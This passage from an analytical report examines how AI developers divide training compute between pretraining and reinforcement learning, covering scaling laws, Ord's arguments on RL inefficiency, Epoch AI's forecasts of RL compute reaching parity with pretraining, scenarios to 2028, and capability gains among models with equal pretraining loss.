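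The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues are the closest thing to a law covering pretraining and RL together. They ran RL from 36 combinations of model size and pretraining, and fitted:

score = f(pretraining loss) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

The first term is the score at a reference amount of RL compute, C_ref. The second is the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute, which depends on the number of parameters N and pretraining tokens T. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same RL, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99. Those pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The team also pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model, mainly on mathematical text, and found the same pattern across 14 versions saved between 10 and 200 billion tokens.

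Better pretraining thus increases the gains from RL, so a developer that adds compute only to RL gains less from it than one that also improves pretraining. However, the chess runs used at most about 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, roughly a hundredth of the corrected figure for R1-Zero.

### Ord's argument from information

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, gives a theoretical reason to expect poor returns from RL. His essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information each type of training gives a model to learn from.

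In pretraining, a model learns from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model could learn from it. A partly trained model can already guess much of what comes next, so Ord puts the usual figure at about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes a whole rollout and then learns only whether it succeeded. This gives it at most 1 bit per rollout, when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the average is 0.47 bits.

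With RL rollouts of 10,000 tokens, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits of information per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For long agent tasks that take a million tokens, it gets 3 million times less. Both gaps are a third wider when measured per operation instead of per token, because in RL the model has to generate each token as well as train on it.

R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, at one bit each, supplied at most 0.7 megabytes of information about right and wrong answers, while the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, at 3 bits per token, supplied about 5.5 terabytes. Yet the RL turned a base model into a capable reasoner, so a count of bits is a poor measure of capability. Ord similarly concedes that knowing whether a solution worked is almost always useful, while much of the text on the internet teaches little of value. Developers can also give partial credit, which conveys more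 than one bit per rollout. Ord suspects that RL's inefficiency will lead to narrow gains, with models improving more on what they practise than on everything else. The weak transfer from mathematics in Tan's experiments fits that suspicion.

### Ord's argument from OpenAI's charts

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, by Ord, compares two charts that OpenAI released with o1, each showing AIME scores over a hundredfold range of compute. Scaling inference by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while scaling RL by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%. Ord measures the RL slope as half the inference slope, so going from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much compute instead of 100 times. A later OpenAI chart is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from early o1 to o3.

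These readings are rough. A gain of exactly 33 points per hundredfold increase would put the factor at about 4,000. But comparisons of finished models support the same conclusion. o3 reached the same score as o1 with about a third as many tokens, so its tenfold increase in RL had about the same effect as a threefold increase in inference.

Ord then estimates what RL would have to do to match a step between generations of GPT models:

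1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. Two earlier studies, by Andy Jones and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, suggest that it takes about 1,000 times more inference to match 100 times more training.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so three become six.
4. One such step would therefore need about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

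When RL used far less compute than pretraining, scaling it up was worthwhile even for small gains, because it added little to the total. Increasing RL from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

One reader pointed out to Ord that the argument from information does not explain the shallow slope in these charts. Suppose RL always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, that constant factor shifts the whole curve to the right without changing its slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as it proceeded.

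Ord accepted the objection and suggested a cause. During R1-Zero's training, rollouts grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000, or roughly one token per step. If length rises in proportion to the number of steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. That would halve the slope. This is a plausible partial explanation, but it depends on developers letting rollouts grow. The reader guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. On the reader's guess, a GPT-sized step would take 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute, which is still expensive but far less than the millionfold increase Ord's figures imply.

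In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI objects that the evidence is limited because OpenAI removed the numbers from the original axis and the slopes come from a few points. It also notes that better algorithms can steepen the curve, and that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO, an older method.

On the saturating curve, with B = 2, close to ScaleRL's fitted value, a model goes from 20% to 80% of its eventual gain when compute rises fourfold. If the same gain took 10,000 times as much compute, B would be only 0.3. The comparison is loose, because ScaleRL's curve levels off at about 61% on one set of problems and OpenAI's chart covers much earlier stages of learning. Even so, a slope read from o1 and o3 is weak evidence about RL methods developed since.

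### How much of the gain comes from longer answers

RL also teaches models to write much longer answers, which take more compute each time someone uses the model. Ord argues that most of the improvement in the first reasoning models came from the extra length. He tests this by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he takes to be the model it was built on.

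The method fits a line to the reasoning model's scores at different answer lengths to estimate what it would score with answers as short as the older model's. Subtracting the older model's score gives the "RL boost", the improvement at equal length. Any further gain comes from writing longer answers.

| Benchmark | RL boost at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Longer answers' share of the total |
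|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Using the same data, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had attributed about half of the improvement to RL. They compared the older model to the reasoning model with "thinking" switched off, but the reasoning model's answers were still about twice as long, a difference that Ord's method removes.

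The split is a better guide to where compute is used than to what caused the gains. Without RL, the older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens, so the 28 points may depend on both the training and the extra tokens. The estimate also comes from a single pair of models, early in the growth of RL. If Anthropic made other improvements between them, the true RL boost would be even smaller than estimated.

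### More inference with the same weights

The two basic ways to use more compute on a question without retraining are to have the model reason at greater length, or to have it make many separate attempts and select the best. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, model both as a search through a network of skills. They reproduce the pattern seen in practice, where accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and find that the better strategy depends on the task's difficulty and the model's ability. According to Ord, accuracy on reasoning tests commonly rises from 20% to 80% with 100 times more inference compute, though some combinations of model and test level off earlier.

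Repeated attempts are easier to analyse. If each of N attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 0.7/p attempts, which is 69 if p is one in a hundred and about 690,000 if p is one in a million.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on BoxNet, a planning task. The base model solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt and 34% within 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics, it solved 9.9% and 51%. The base model with 1,024 attempts thus solved more than three times as many problems as the RL-trained model with one. If all problems had been equally hard, a model with a 3.8% success rate would have solved virtually all of them within 1,024 attempts. But the base model failed on two thirds, so its chance of solving most of those on any one attempt was probably around one in a thousand or lower.

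The same team found a different trade-off on most mathematics tests, where RL raised the score on a single attempt but lowered it at 1,024 attempts. In 16 attempts at a question, the trained model used 2.66 different approaches on average, compared with the base model's 3.24. RL seems to have made the model more reliable at methods it already had, but less varied. However, about 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts. In the chess study, RL also raised the probability of some correct moves that had been very unlikely before, especially on hard puzzles, but it reinforced some wrong moves too.

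For open-ended tasks without a right answer, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) proposes a yardstick based on Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1. If a model makes eleven independent attempts at a task, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten beats the eleventh with odds of 10 to 1. Making ten attempts and keeping the best is therefore worth 400 points, and each further tenfold increase in attempts adds another 400. An agent that gains less than this from working longer would do better to start again several times and keep the best result, provided there is a way to identify it.

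### Exchanging training for inference

Estimates differ on how much training a given amount of inference replaces, even when they cite the same work. Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson for a rate at which 1,000 times more inference replaces 100 times more training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) describes Villalobos and Atkinson's model as an equal exchange, in which halving inference compute and doubling training compute leaves performance unchanged.

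The exchange rate affects whether a developer should add training or inference. At Ord's rate, matching the improvement from ten times more training takes about 32 times more inference. Adding inference then uses less compute overall only if the model's lifetime use would otherwise take less than about 29% of its training compute. At an equal exchange, the limit is 100%. A widely used product will usually exceed either limit, so its developer has good reason to keep training. Extra inference uses less compute for a model that someone runs a few times on an important problem.

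Developers can also plan for inference before training starts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) compares models given equal inference budgets, so smaller models make more attempts. Under this constraint, the best model is smaller and trained on more text than the standard pretraining rules recommend. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) finds in a simplified mathematical model that training can also make each extra attempt more productive. While that effect lasts, the best split puts more compute into training than a fixed exchange rate between training and inference compute would suggest.

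Extra inference cannot make up for less training when the model has almost no chance of success, however many times it tries. Epoch AI says that RL has made some tasks possible that models could not do before with any amount of inference, including many of the long software tasks used by METR, a group that tests AI agents. Extra inference also stops helping when nobody can tell good answers from bad. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified setup in which a second model picks the best of several answers. In this setup, extra inference helps more than extra training data if the judge is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

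Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Some of the decline comes from training small models on the output of large ones, and Epoch AI warns that such models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

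### The best split of a fixed budget

How a developer should divide its training compute between pretraining and RL depends on whether RL does something pretraining cannot or adds more of what pretraining already does. Two simple models, neither fitted to data, illustrate the difference. In both, P is pretraining compute, R is RL compute, and P + R is fixed.

**Separate errors.** Suppose pretraining reduces one source of error, such as missing knowledge, and RL reduces another, such as careless reasoning:

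total error = a × P^−α + b × R^−β

At the best split, moving one unit of compute between the stages changes nothing, so both must reduce error equally at the margin:

αa × P^−(α+1) = βb × R^−(β+1)

Solving for R shows that it should grow in proportion to P^((α+1)/(β+1)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is above 1 and RL should grow faster than pretraining. The RL error then falls more slowly and remains large, so a growing share of the budget should go to reducing it.

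**Substitutes.** Now suppose both stages add to a single capability:

capability = u × P^α + v × R^β, with α and β between 0 and 1

By the same reasoning, R grows in proportion to P^((1−α)/(1−β)). If β is smaller than α, the exponent is now below 1, and the share of the budget spent on pretraining rises because pretraining has the better return.

The table applies both models to a developer that starts with a 10% RL share, using α = 0.3 and β = 0.15.

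| Growth in pretraining compute | Best RL share, separate errors | Best RL share, substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 13% | 7% |
| 100 times | 17% | 5% |
| 1,000 times | 21% | 3% |

Poor returns on RL therefore raise its share of compute in one model and lower it in the other. In both, the share changes too slowly to explain by itself a jump from 1% to 50% within a year or two. Such a jump is better explained by developers catching up after devoting far too little compute to RL.

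If gains are log-linear in compute at both stages, RL's best share of compute stays the same as the total budget grows. That share equals RL's gain per tenfold increase in compute divided by the sum of the two stages' gains. On Ord's figures, a tenfold increase yields three times as much gain in pretraining as in RL, so RL's best share is a quarter of the budget. Even very pessimistic estimates of RL's returns can therefore justify a sizeable share.

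Experiments and more detailed theory do not settle whether the best share of compute to spend after pretraining rises or falls as the budget grows. Using a scaling law they fitted to chess experiments, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best RL share rises from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model is best to 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model is. That calculation optimises the score on a single attempt. When the model had 16 attempts, extra pretraining often helped more than RL. The largest budget was 10²¹ FLOP, at least ten thousand times less than the EU's threshold.

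*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) mathematically solved a much simpler system, with fine-tuning as well as pretraining and RL. The model has to make a series of yes-or-no decisions, and RL rewards it only if all are correct. A model that guesses will get six in a row right once in 64 tries, and twelve in a row once in 4,096, so it learns almost nothing from RL at first. Fine-tuning gets the model past this slow start by correcting each decision separately. In the best split of compute, pretraining always had the largest share, while RL's share rose and then fell as the budget grew. Noisier fine-tuning data shifted the best split towards RL.

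All of these calculations use the same score to measure both stages. But some skills, such as operating a particular piece of software over hundreds of steps, barely appear in pretraining text. A developer that wants these skills has to train them with RL, whatever the best split of compute is for mathematics or chess, and may end up using most of its training compute on RL.

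## Forecasts of the share and how they have fared

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that RL compute would catch up with the largest training runs in about a year. xAI and Cursor have since described RL runs about as large as pretraining or larger. Google and Alibaba seem to have been far below that level at the start of 2026, and most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less compute in total than the forecast implied for RL alone. Once RL has caught up, its past growth no longer helps predict the share, because RL and pretraining then compete for the same budget.

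### Epoch AI's 2025 forecast

Epoch AI based its forecast on OpenAI's chart for o3. The model apparently used ten times as much RL compute as o1 and came out four months later. The largest training runs at the time used just over 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI reasoned that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would reach that scale, perhaps within a year. After that, it could grow only about as fast as total training compute, which was rising roughly fourfold a year. Epoch AI thought progress in reasoning models might also slow at that point.

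The growth rate came from a single pair of models. For the starting level, Epoch AI relied mainly on its estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which scored similarly to o1 on benchmarks. It also cited Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that companies were working quickly to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions of dollars and then billions. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so hundreds of millions of dollars would buy around 10²⁶ FLOP.

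Epoch AI gave several reasons why RL compute might grow more slowly. Developers could run out of suitable problems, or find that the training did little for skills outside mathematics and coding. They might also need far more compute for experiments to choose problems and reward models than for the final run. But better data and algorithms could keep reasoning models improving even after compute growth slowed.

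### Months to parity

The time RL needs to draw level with pretraining depends on the initial gap and on how much faster RL grows. Tenfold growth every four months adds 0.25 powers of ten a month. Fourfold growth a year adds 0.05. The gap therefore closes by 0.20 powers of ten a month:

months to parity = log₁₀(pretraining FLOP ÷ RL FLOP) ÷ 0.20

If RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it must grow a hundredfold to match it, which takes ten months. If it starts at 10%, it takes five months. The table also shows faster and slower growth because Epoch AI considered a range of three to five months for each tenfold increase.

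| RL at the start, relative to pretraining | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.5 months | 13.5 months | 18 months |
| 1% | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 10% | 3.5 months | 5 months | 7 months |
| 20% | 2.5 months | 3.5 months | 4.5 months |

If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, even a large error in its starting level changes the date it catches up with the largest runs by less than a year. Epoch AI's figure for R1, 6 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2025, was 30 to 100 times too high. Starting from that figure, RL compute would have caught up in December 2025, which agrees with Epoch AI's expectation of convergence by 2026. Starting from the corrected 0.6–2 × 10²² FLOP, it would have caught up between August and October 2026.

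The calculation also assumes that pretraining compute grows steadily, but a developer may use one base model for a long time. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If pretraining compute stays fixed, RL compute that starts at 1% of it needs only eight months to match it.

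The share can fall just as abruptly when the developer changes base models. For example, if RL used as much compute as pretraining for one base model, and the next takes ten times as much compute to pretrain, the same amount of RL would bring the post-training share down from 50% to 9%. A company's share may rise between base models and fall at each new one, which makes a trend fitted to a few releases unreliable.

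### After parity

RL compute equals total training compute multiplied by RL's share. Once that share reaches 50%, it can at most double, so growth in RL compute beyond a factor of two must come from growth in total training compute.

If the earlier growth rates continued for a year after RL compute matched pretraining compute, RL would grow 1,000-fold and pretraining fourfold. RL would then make up 99.6% of training compute, and the total would be 500 times larger, which no developer could pay for.

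Assuming that both stages slow to fourfold growth makes the total plausible, but it also fixes the share at 50%. Epoch AI forecast when RL's growth would slow, but not where the share would settle. That level depends on how developers divide each addition to the budget, and in the previous section's models the best share can rise or fall as the budget grows.

The budget itself could grow quickly for some time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. These developers can therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows, by taking a larger part of it. Compute for both stages could then grow rapidly at the same time, though OpenAI could increase its total at most seven- to tenfold in this way.

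### Tasks and graders

Pretraining could draw on the whole internet, but developers have to build or buy most RL tasks. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling RL environments, the simulated workplaces in which a model attempts tasks. An environment that reproduces a working website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. For professional work, developers also hire specialists such as doctors and lawyers to write tasks, solutions and marking criteria.

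Automation helps most with code, because existing tests can check the answer. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with 450,000 proposed code changes from GitHub. Its software set up each project and kept a task only if some tests failed before the change and passed afterwards. That left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. Another project, SWE-smith, makes tasks by inserting bugs into working programs.

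RL uses 8 FLOP per parameter per token and pretraining uses 6, so RL matches pretraining compute when it uses three quarters as many tokens. For a base model trained on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, that is 11 trillion. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks for V3.2. With 64 attempts at each task and 100,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the set generates 0.16 trillion tokens, so reaching 11 trillion would take about 70 passes. Tan and colleagues found no noticeable harm from 25 passes, but overfitting at 100. By this rough calculation, a set of this size might be too small for RL to match pretraining compute, unless the developer adds other tasks or the attempts get longer.

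Some tasks make RL more expensive without adding many operations. Kourabi and Patel point out that a single biology experiment can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars and take hours. Training on such experiments could greatly improve a model's scientific work and still leave the post-training share of FLOP low.

### Longer rollouts and low utilisation

If each attempt used a million tokens instead of 100,000, training on the same coding tasks would reach parity in seven passes. Longer rollouts let a developer use more compute on a limited set of tasks, but they also take more time because a model generates each rollout one token at a time. At an assumed 100 tokens per second, a million tokens take 2.8 hours. If each training step has to wait for its rollouts, 1,000 steps would take 116 days, and R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would take more than three years.

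Developers can shorten the wait by updating the weights while the slowest rollouts are still running. Kourabi and Patel report that this can double the number of updates in the same time. Making more attempts in parallel also increases the compute used in each step, but the model does not learn from its earlier attempts any sooner.

Low utilisation during post-training also reduces its share of compute. If a developer divides its chip time equally between pretraining and post-training, post-training accounts for 33% of the FLOP at the midpoints of the utilisation ranges that Epoch AI assumes.

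Cheaper chips for generation would raise that figure. Kourabi and Patel think Amazon's Trainium chips suit RL well because memory limits the speed of generation, and Trainium's memory is relatively cheap. They say Anthropic is acquiring many of these chips. If such chips halved the cost of an RL operation, equal spending on the two stages would buy equal FLOP, and the share would rise from 33% to 50%.

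### Limits and new returns in pretraining

A shortage of text could push developers towards RL. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 1/32 of its parameters for each token needs about 240 training tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP run would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion before 2023, including poor text.

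Developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss. The pretraining sets for Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout contained 36 and 40 trillion tokens, so using such a set five times would supply up to 200 trillion tokens. At 240 tokens per active parameter, that is enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. A developer now pretraining with 10²⁶ FLOP would reach this limit in about 20 months if its pretraining compute grew fourfold a year, though one with more text or a less sparse model could go further.

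For now, pretraining is attracting more effort again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, by one measure of prediction error, OpenAI's base models have improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. The pseudonymous commentator gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, some of the improvement is catch-up, and the pace may not last.

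In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) expects the large developers to keep investing in pretraining. He notes that OpenAI did not plot its results against training FLOP. The improvement could therefore come from larger runs, which lower the post-training share, or from better methods, which need not change it.

### The forecast in late 2026

xAI, with Grok 4 in July 2025, and Cursor, with Composer 1.5 in February 2026, seem to have reached parity roughly when Epoch AI expected. But Cursor's base models are small, so it is a poor guide to the largest runs. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) nevertheless concludes that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at frontier companies in general. Yet its other examples include DeepSeek-R1, whose RL used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining.

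Other large developers were far from parity. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel put post-training for Alibaba's Qwen models at around 5% of pretraining compute. They thought Google had probably used less than 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and more for Gemini 3, though still little compared with its competitors. These are SemiAnalysis's estimates, and neither company has published figures.

Anthropic has provided a better test of the absolute amounts. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic clarified that the figure includes RL, as backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*. Epoch AI's inputs imply a forecast of almost 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for RL alone at the end of 2025, so most of these models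 used less than about a quarter of the forecast amount of RL compute.

The starting level could explain much of that gap. Starting from R1's corrected figure and growing at the same rate, RL compute would have reached only 0.6–2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by January 2026 and passed 10²⁶ between April and June. Only the Claude models released later in the year are therefore hard to reconcile with the growth rate. RL's share also can't be worked out from Anthropic's total, since a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have used half of it for RL.

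Outsiders also overestimated pretraining compute. Vladimir Nesov, an independent analyst, guessed that Anthropic pretrained its Opus 4 models with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov now puts some of them below 10²⁶, but notes that the largest Claude models could have used more.

So far there is no evidence for Epoch AI's suggestion that progress might slow after convergence. Its Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms, so the steady rise doesn't mean that RL compute kept growing at its original rate.

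The steady overall rise also hides differences between companies. A blogger on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suggests that Anthropic began large-scale RL later. Another explanation is that coding agents sped up progress, and benchmark scores alone cannot distinguish between the two. If the RL explanation is right, any single date for the whole industry would be wrong for some developers.

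Nobody outside the companies can check whether growth in RL compute slowed to fourfold per year once RL caught up. That would require RL FLOP figures for several successive models from one developer, and no leading developer has published them.

### Three scenarios to 2028

The scenarios below illustrate how far the share could move by the end of 2028. They are not probability estimates. All three concern a leading developer's final training run, measured in FLOP, and assume that the run's total compute grows fourfold a year, or 16-fold in two years. They also assume that post-training's share today is between 5% and 50%, from Kourabi and Patel's estimates up to parity with pretraining.

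In the **pretraining-led** scenario, base models keep improving, while a shortage of good tasks and graders limits growth in post-training compute to twofold a year. Post-training compute grows fourfold by the end of 2028 while total compute grows 16-fold, so the post-training share falls to a quarter of today's level. Ord similarly expects further large increases in RL compute to become impractical soon.

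In the balanced case, developers divide the compute budget between pretraining and post-training according to how much each improves the model. If gains at each stage grow with the logarithm of compute, the best post-training share is 25% using Ord's figures, or 50% if a tenfold increase in compute brings the same improvement at either stage.

In the **RL-led** scenario, limited text holds pretraining compute to twofold growth a year, while longer tasks and more efficient generation let RL use the rest of the budget. More efficient RL methods would also help, and Epoch AI thinks they have probably improved substantially since o1 and o3. Pretraining's share falls to a quarter of today's level. A developer that starts with 5% of its compute in post-training would have to increase post-training compute about 240-fold, which is still far slower growth than tenfold every four months.

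| Scenario | Growth assumed to the end of 2028 | Post-training share | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-led | Post-training 4-fold, total 16-fold | 1–13% | Leading developers use a quarter or more of training compute for post-training on newly pretrained, larger base models |
| Balanced | Total 16-fold, divided by returns | 25–50% | Leading developers stay below 15% or above 75% through two new base models |
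| RL-led | Pretraining 4-fold, total 16-fold | 76–88% | Leading developers increase pretraining compute more than fourfold before the end of 2028 |

Slower growth in the total would bring the outer scenarios closer together. If the total grew threefold a year, the pretraining-led range would be 2–22% and the RL-led range 58–78%.

Anthropic may soon provide evidence on the last of these scenarios. It has delayed a large pretraining run until January 2027, and any further RL on its existing base models before then would raise their post-training share. Nesov guesses that the run will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the 3 × 10²⁶ he assumes for Claude Fable 5.0. That increase would exceed the fourfold growth in pretraining that the RL-led scenario allows by the end of 2028.

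## Capability gains among models with the same pretraining

The share of compute that goes into post-training does not determine how much the model improves. The most direct way to measure the improvement is to compare models that share a base model, or whose base models predict text about equally well. OpenAI and Anthropic made this much easier in late 2026 by publishing the pretraining loss of their models. OpenAI's o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's capability index at almost the same loss. GPT-4.5, which had clearly better pretraining than either, beats GPT-4o by only 10 points. Pretraining has regained importance since those models were released, and OpenAI's loss fell several times faster in 2026 than before. The gains at equal loss don't come from post-training compute alone, because developers also improved their methods and data and let the models write longer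 answers.

### The first reasoning models

GPT-4o answered 48% of the questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, and o1 at its high reasoning setting answered 77%. The test has four options per question, so guessing yields 25%. The reasoning training behind this gain probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. That estimate assumes that the two models share a base model, which is likely because OpenAI's loss figures for them are almost identical.

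DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a firmer case, because its base model and the compute used for RL are both public. RL raised its score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71% and used at most 0.6% as much compute as pretraining. The starting score probably understates what the base model could do, because a base model does not reliably try to answer a question or put its answer where the grading program checks for it. Some of the gain therefore came from learning to do both.

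### Compute-equivalent gain

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training was worth about ten times more pretraining compute on suitable benchmarks, meaning those that reward working through a problem. Such a figure is called a compute-equivalent gain. To calculate one, researchers plot the scores of models without reasoning training against the logarithm of their pretraining compute and fit a line. They extend the line to the reasoning model's score, read off the compute at that point, and divide it by the compute that the model's pretraining actually took. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds b points, and reasoning training adds Δ points, then:

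compute-equivalent gain = 10^(Δ / b)

On GPQA Diamond, o1 gained 29 points. The increase in pretraining compute that would produce the same gain depends heavily on b, the number of points gained per tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The equivalent increase is 10-fold if b is 29, 28-fold if b is 20, and about 5-fold if b is 40. This slope is hard to measure. Models with more pretraining compute also tend to be newer, and their better data and methods account for part of the rise in scores. Attributing the whole rise to compute makes b too high and the equivalent increase too low.

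Longer answers bias the estimate the other way. A reasoning model may write many times more text per question than the models used to fit the line, and the estimate includes the benefit of that extra inference as if it came from training. The relationship also cannot stay linear near the bottom or top of the score range, where scores level off towards guessing or full marks. If the reasoning model outscores every model used to fit the line, the estimate depends on extending the line beyond the data.

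A factor of ten in mathematics doesn't apply to other skills. On a test of memorised facts, where working through the question helps little, the factor could be close to one.

### The loss figures and the capability index

OpenAI published its figures on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by its chief scientist. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Both essays discuss whether developers should use loss to limit the pace of AI development, but the data are just as useful for judging what post-training adds.

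A small difference in pretraining loss can reflect a considerable improvement in prediction. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the base model gave to the token that actually came next. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 means a probability of about 47%.

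The two companies' figures are not comparable. OpenAI tested its models on held-out code from its own codebase, while Anthropic used different data and different units. Kaplan says that only the shapes of the curves can be compared (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Even within one company, loss can shift for reasons unrelated to ability, such as how the developer lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining or how it formats the test text.

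For capability, Kaplan uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index treats every benchmark as an exam question of a certain difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, s measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The software estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so two models can be ranked even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial reference page about the organisation, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

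### Gains at equal loss

The table combines values from both companies' charts, as listed in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), with public scores from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's public index |
|---|---|---|---|
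| GPT-4o to o1 | 0.904 to 0.904 | 127 to 142.5 | 128.3 to 142.3 |
| o1 to o3 | 0.904 to 0.902 | 142.5 to 149 | 142.3 to 146.8 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | 0.904 to 0.876 | 127 to 137 | 128.3 to 137.2 |
| Claude 3.5 to 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 to 0.279 | 130 to 132.9 | 130 to 134.1 |
| Claude 3.6 to 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 to 0.279 | 132.9 to 140.5 | 134.1 to 141.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 to 5.1 | 0.250 to 0.248 | 169.9 to 174.6 | not listed |

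The public index shows the same pattern, with somewhat smaller gains for OpenAI's models. It also puts GPT-4.5 below o3, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates the least it can do, but not the most.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough estimate of how far pretraining loss would have had to fall to match o3's gain. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower, and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's 22-point gain would have required a reduction of about 0.062. OpenAI's loss was falling by 0.022 a year until early 2026, so this would have taken nearly three years. The estimate depends on a single pair of models, and GPT-4.5's post-training may also have differed from GPT-4o's.

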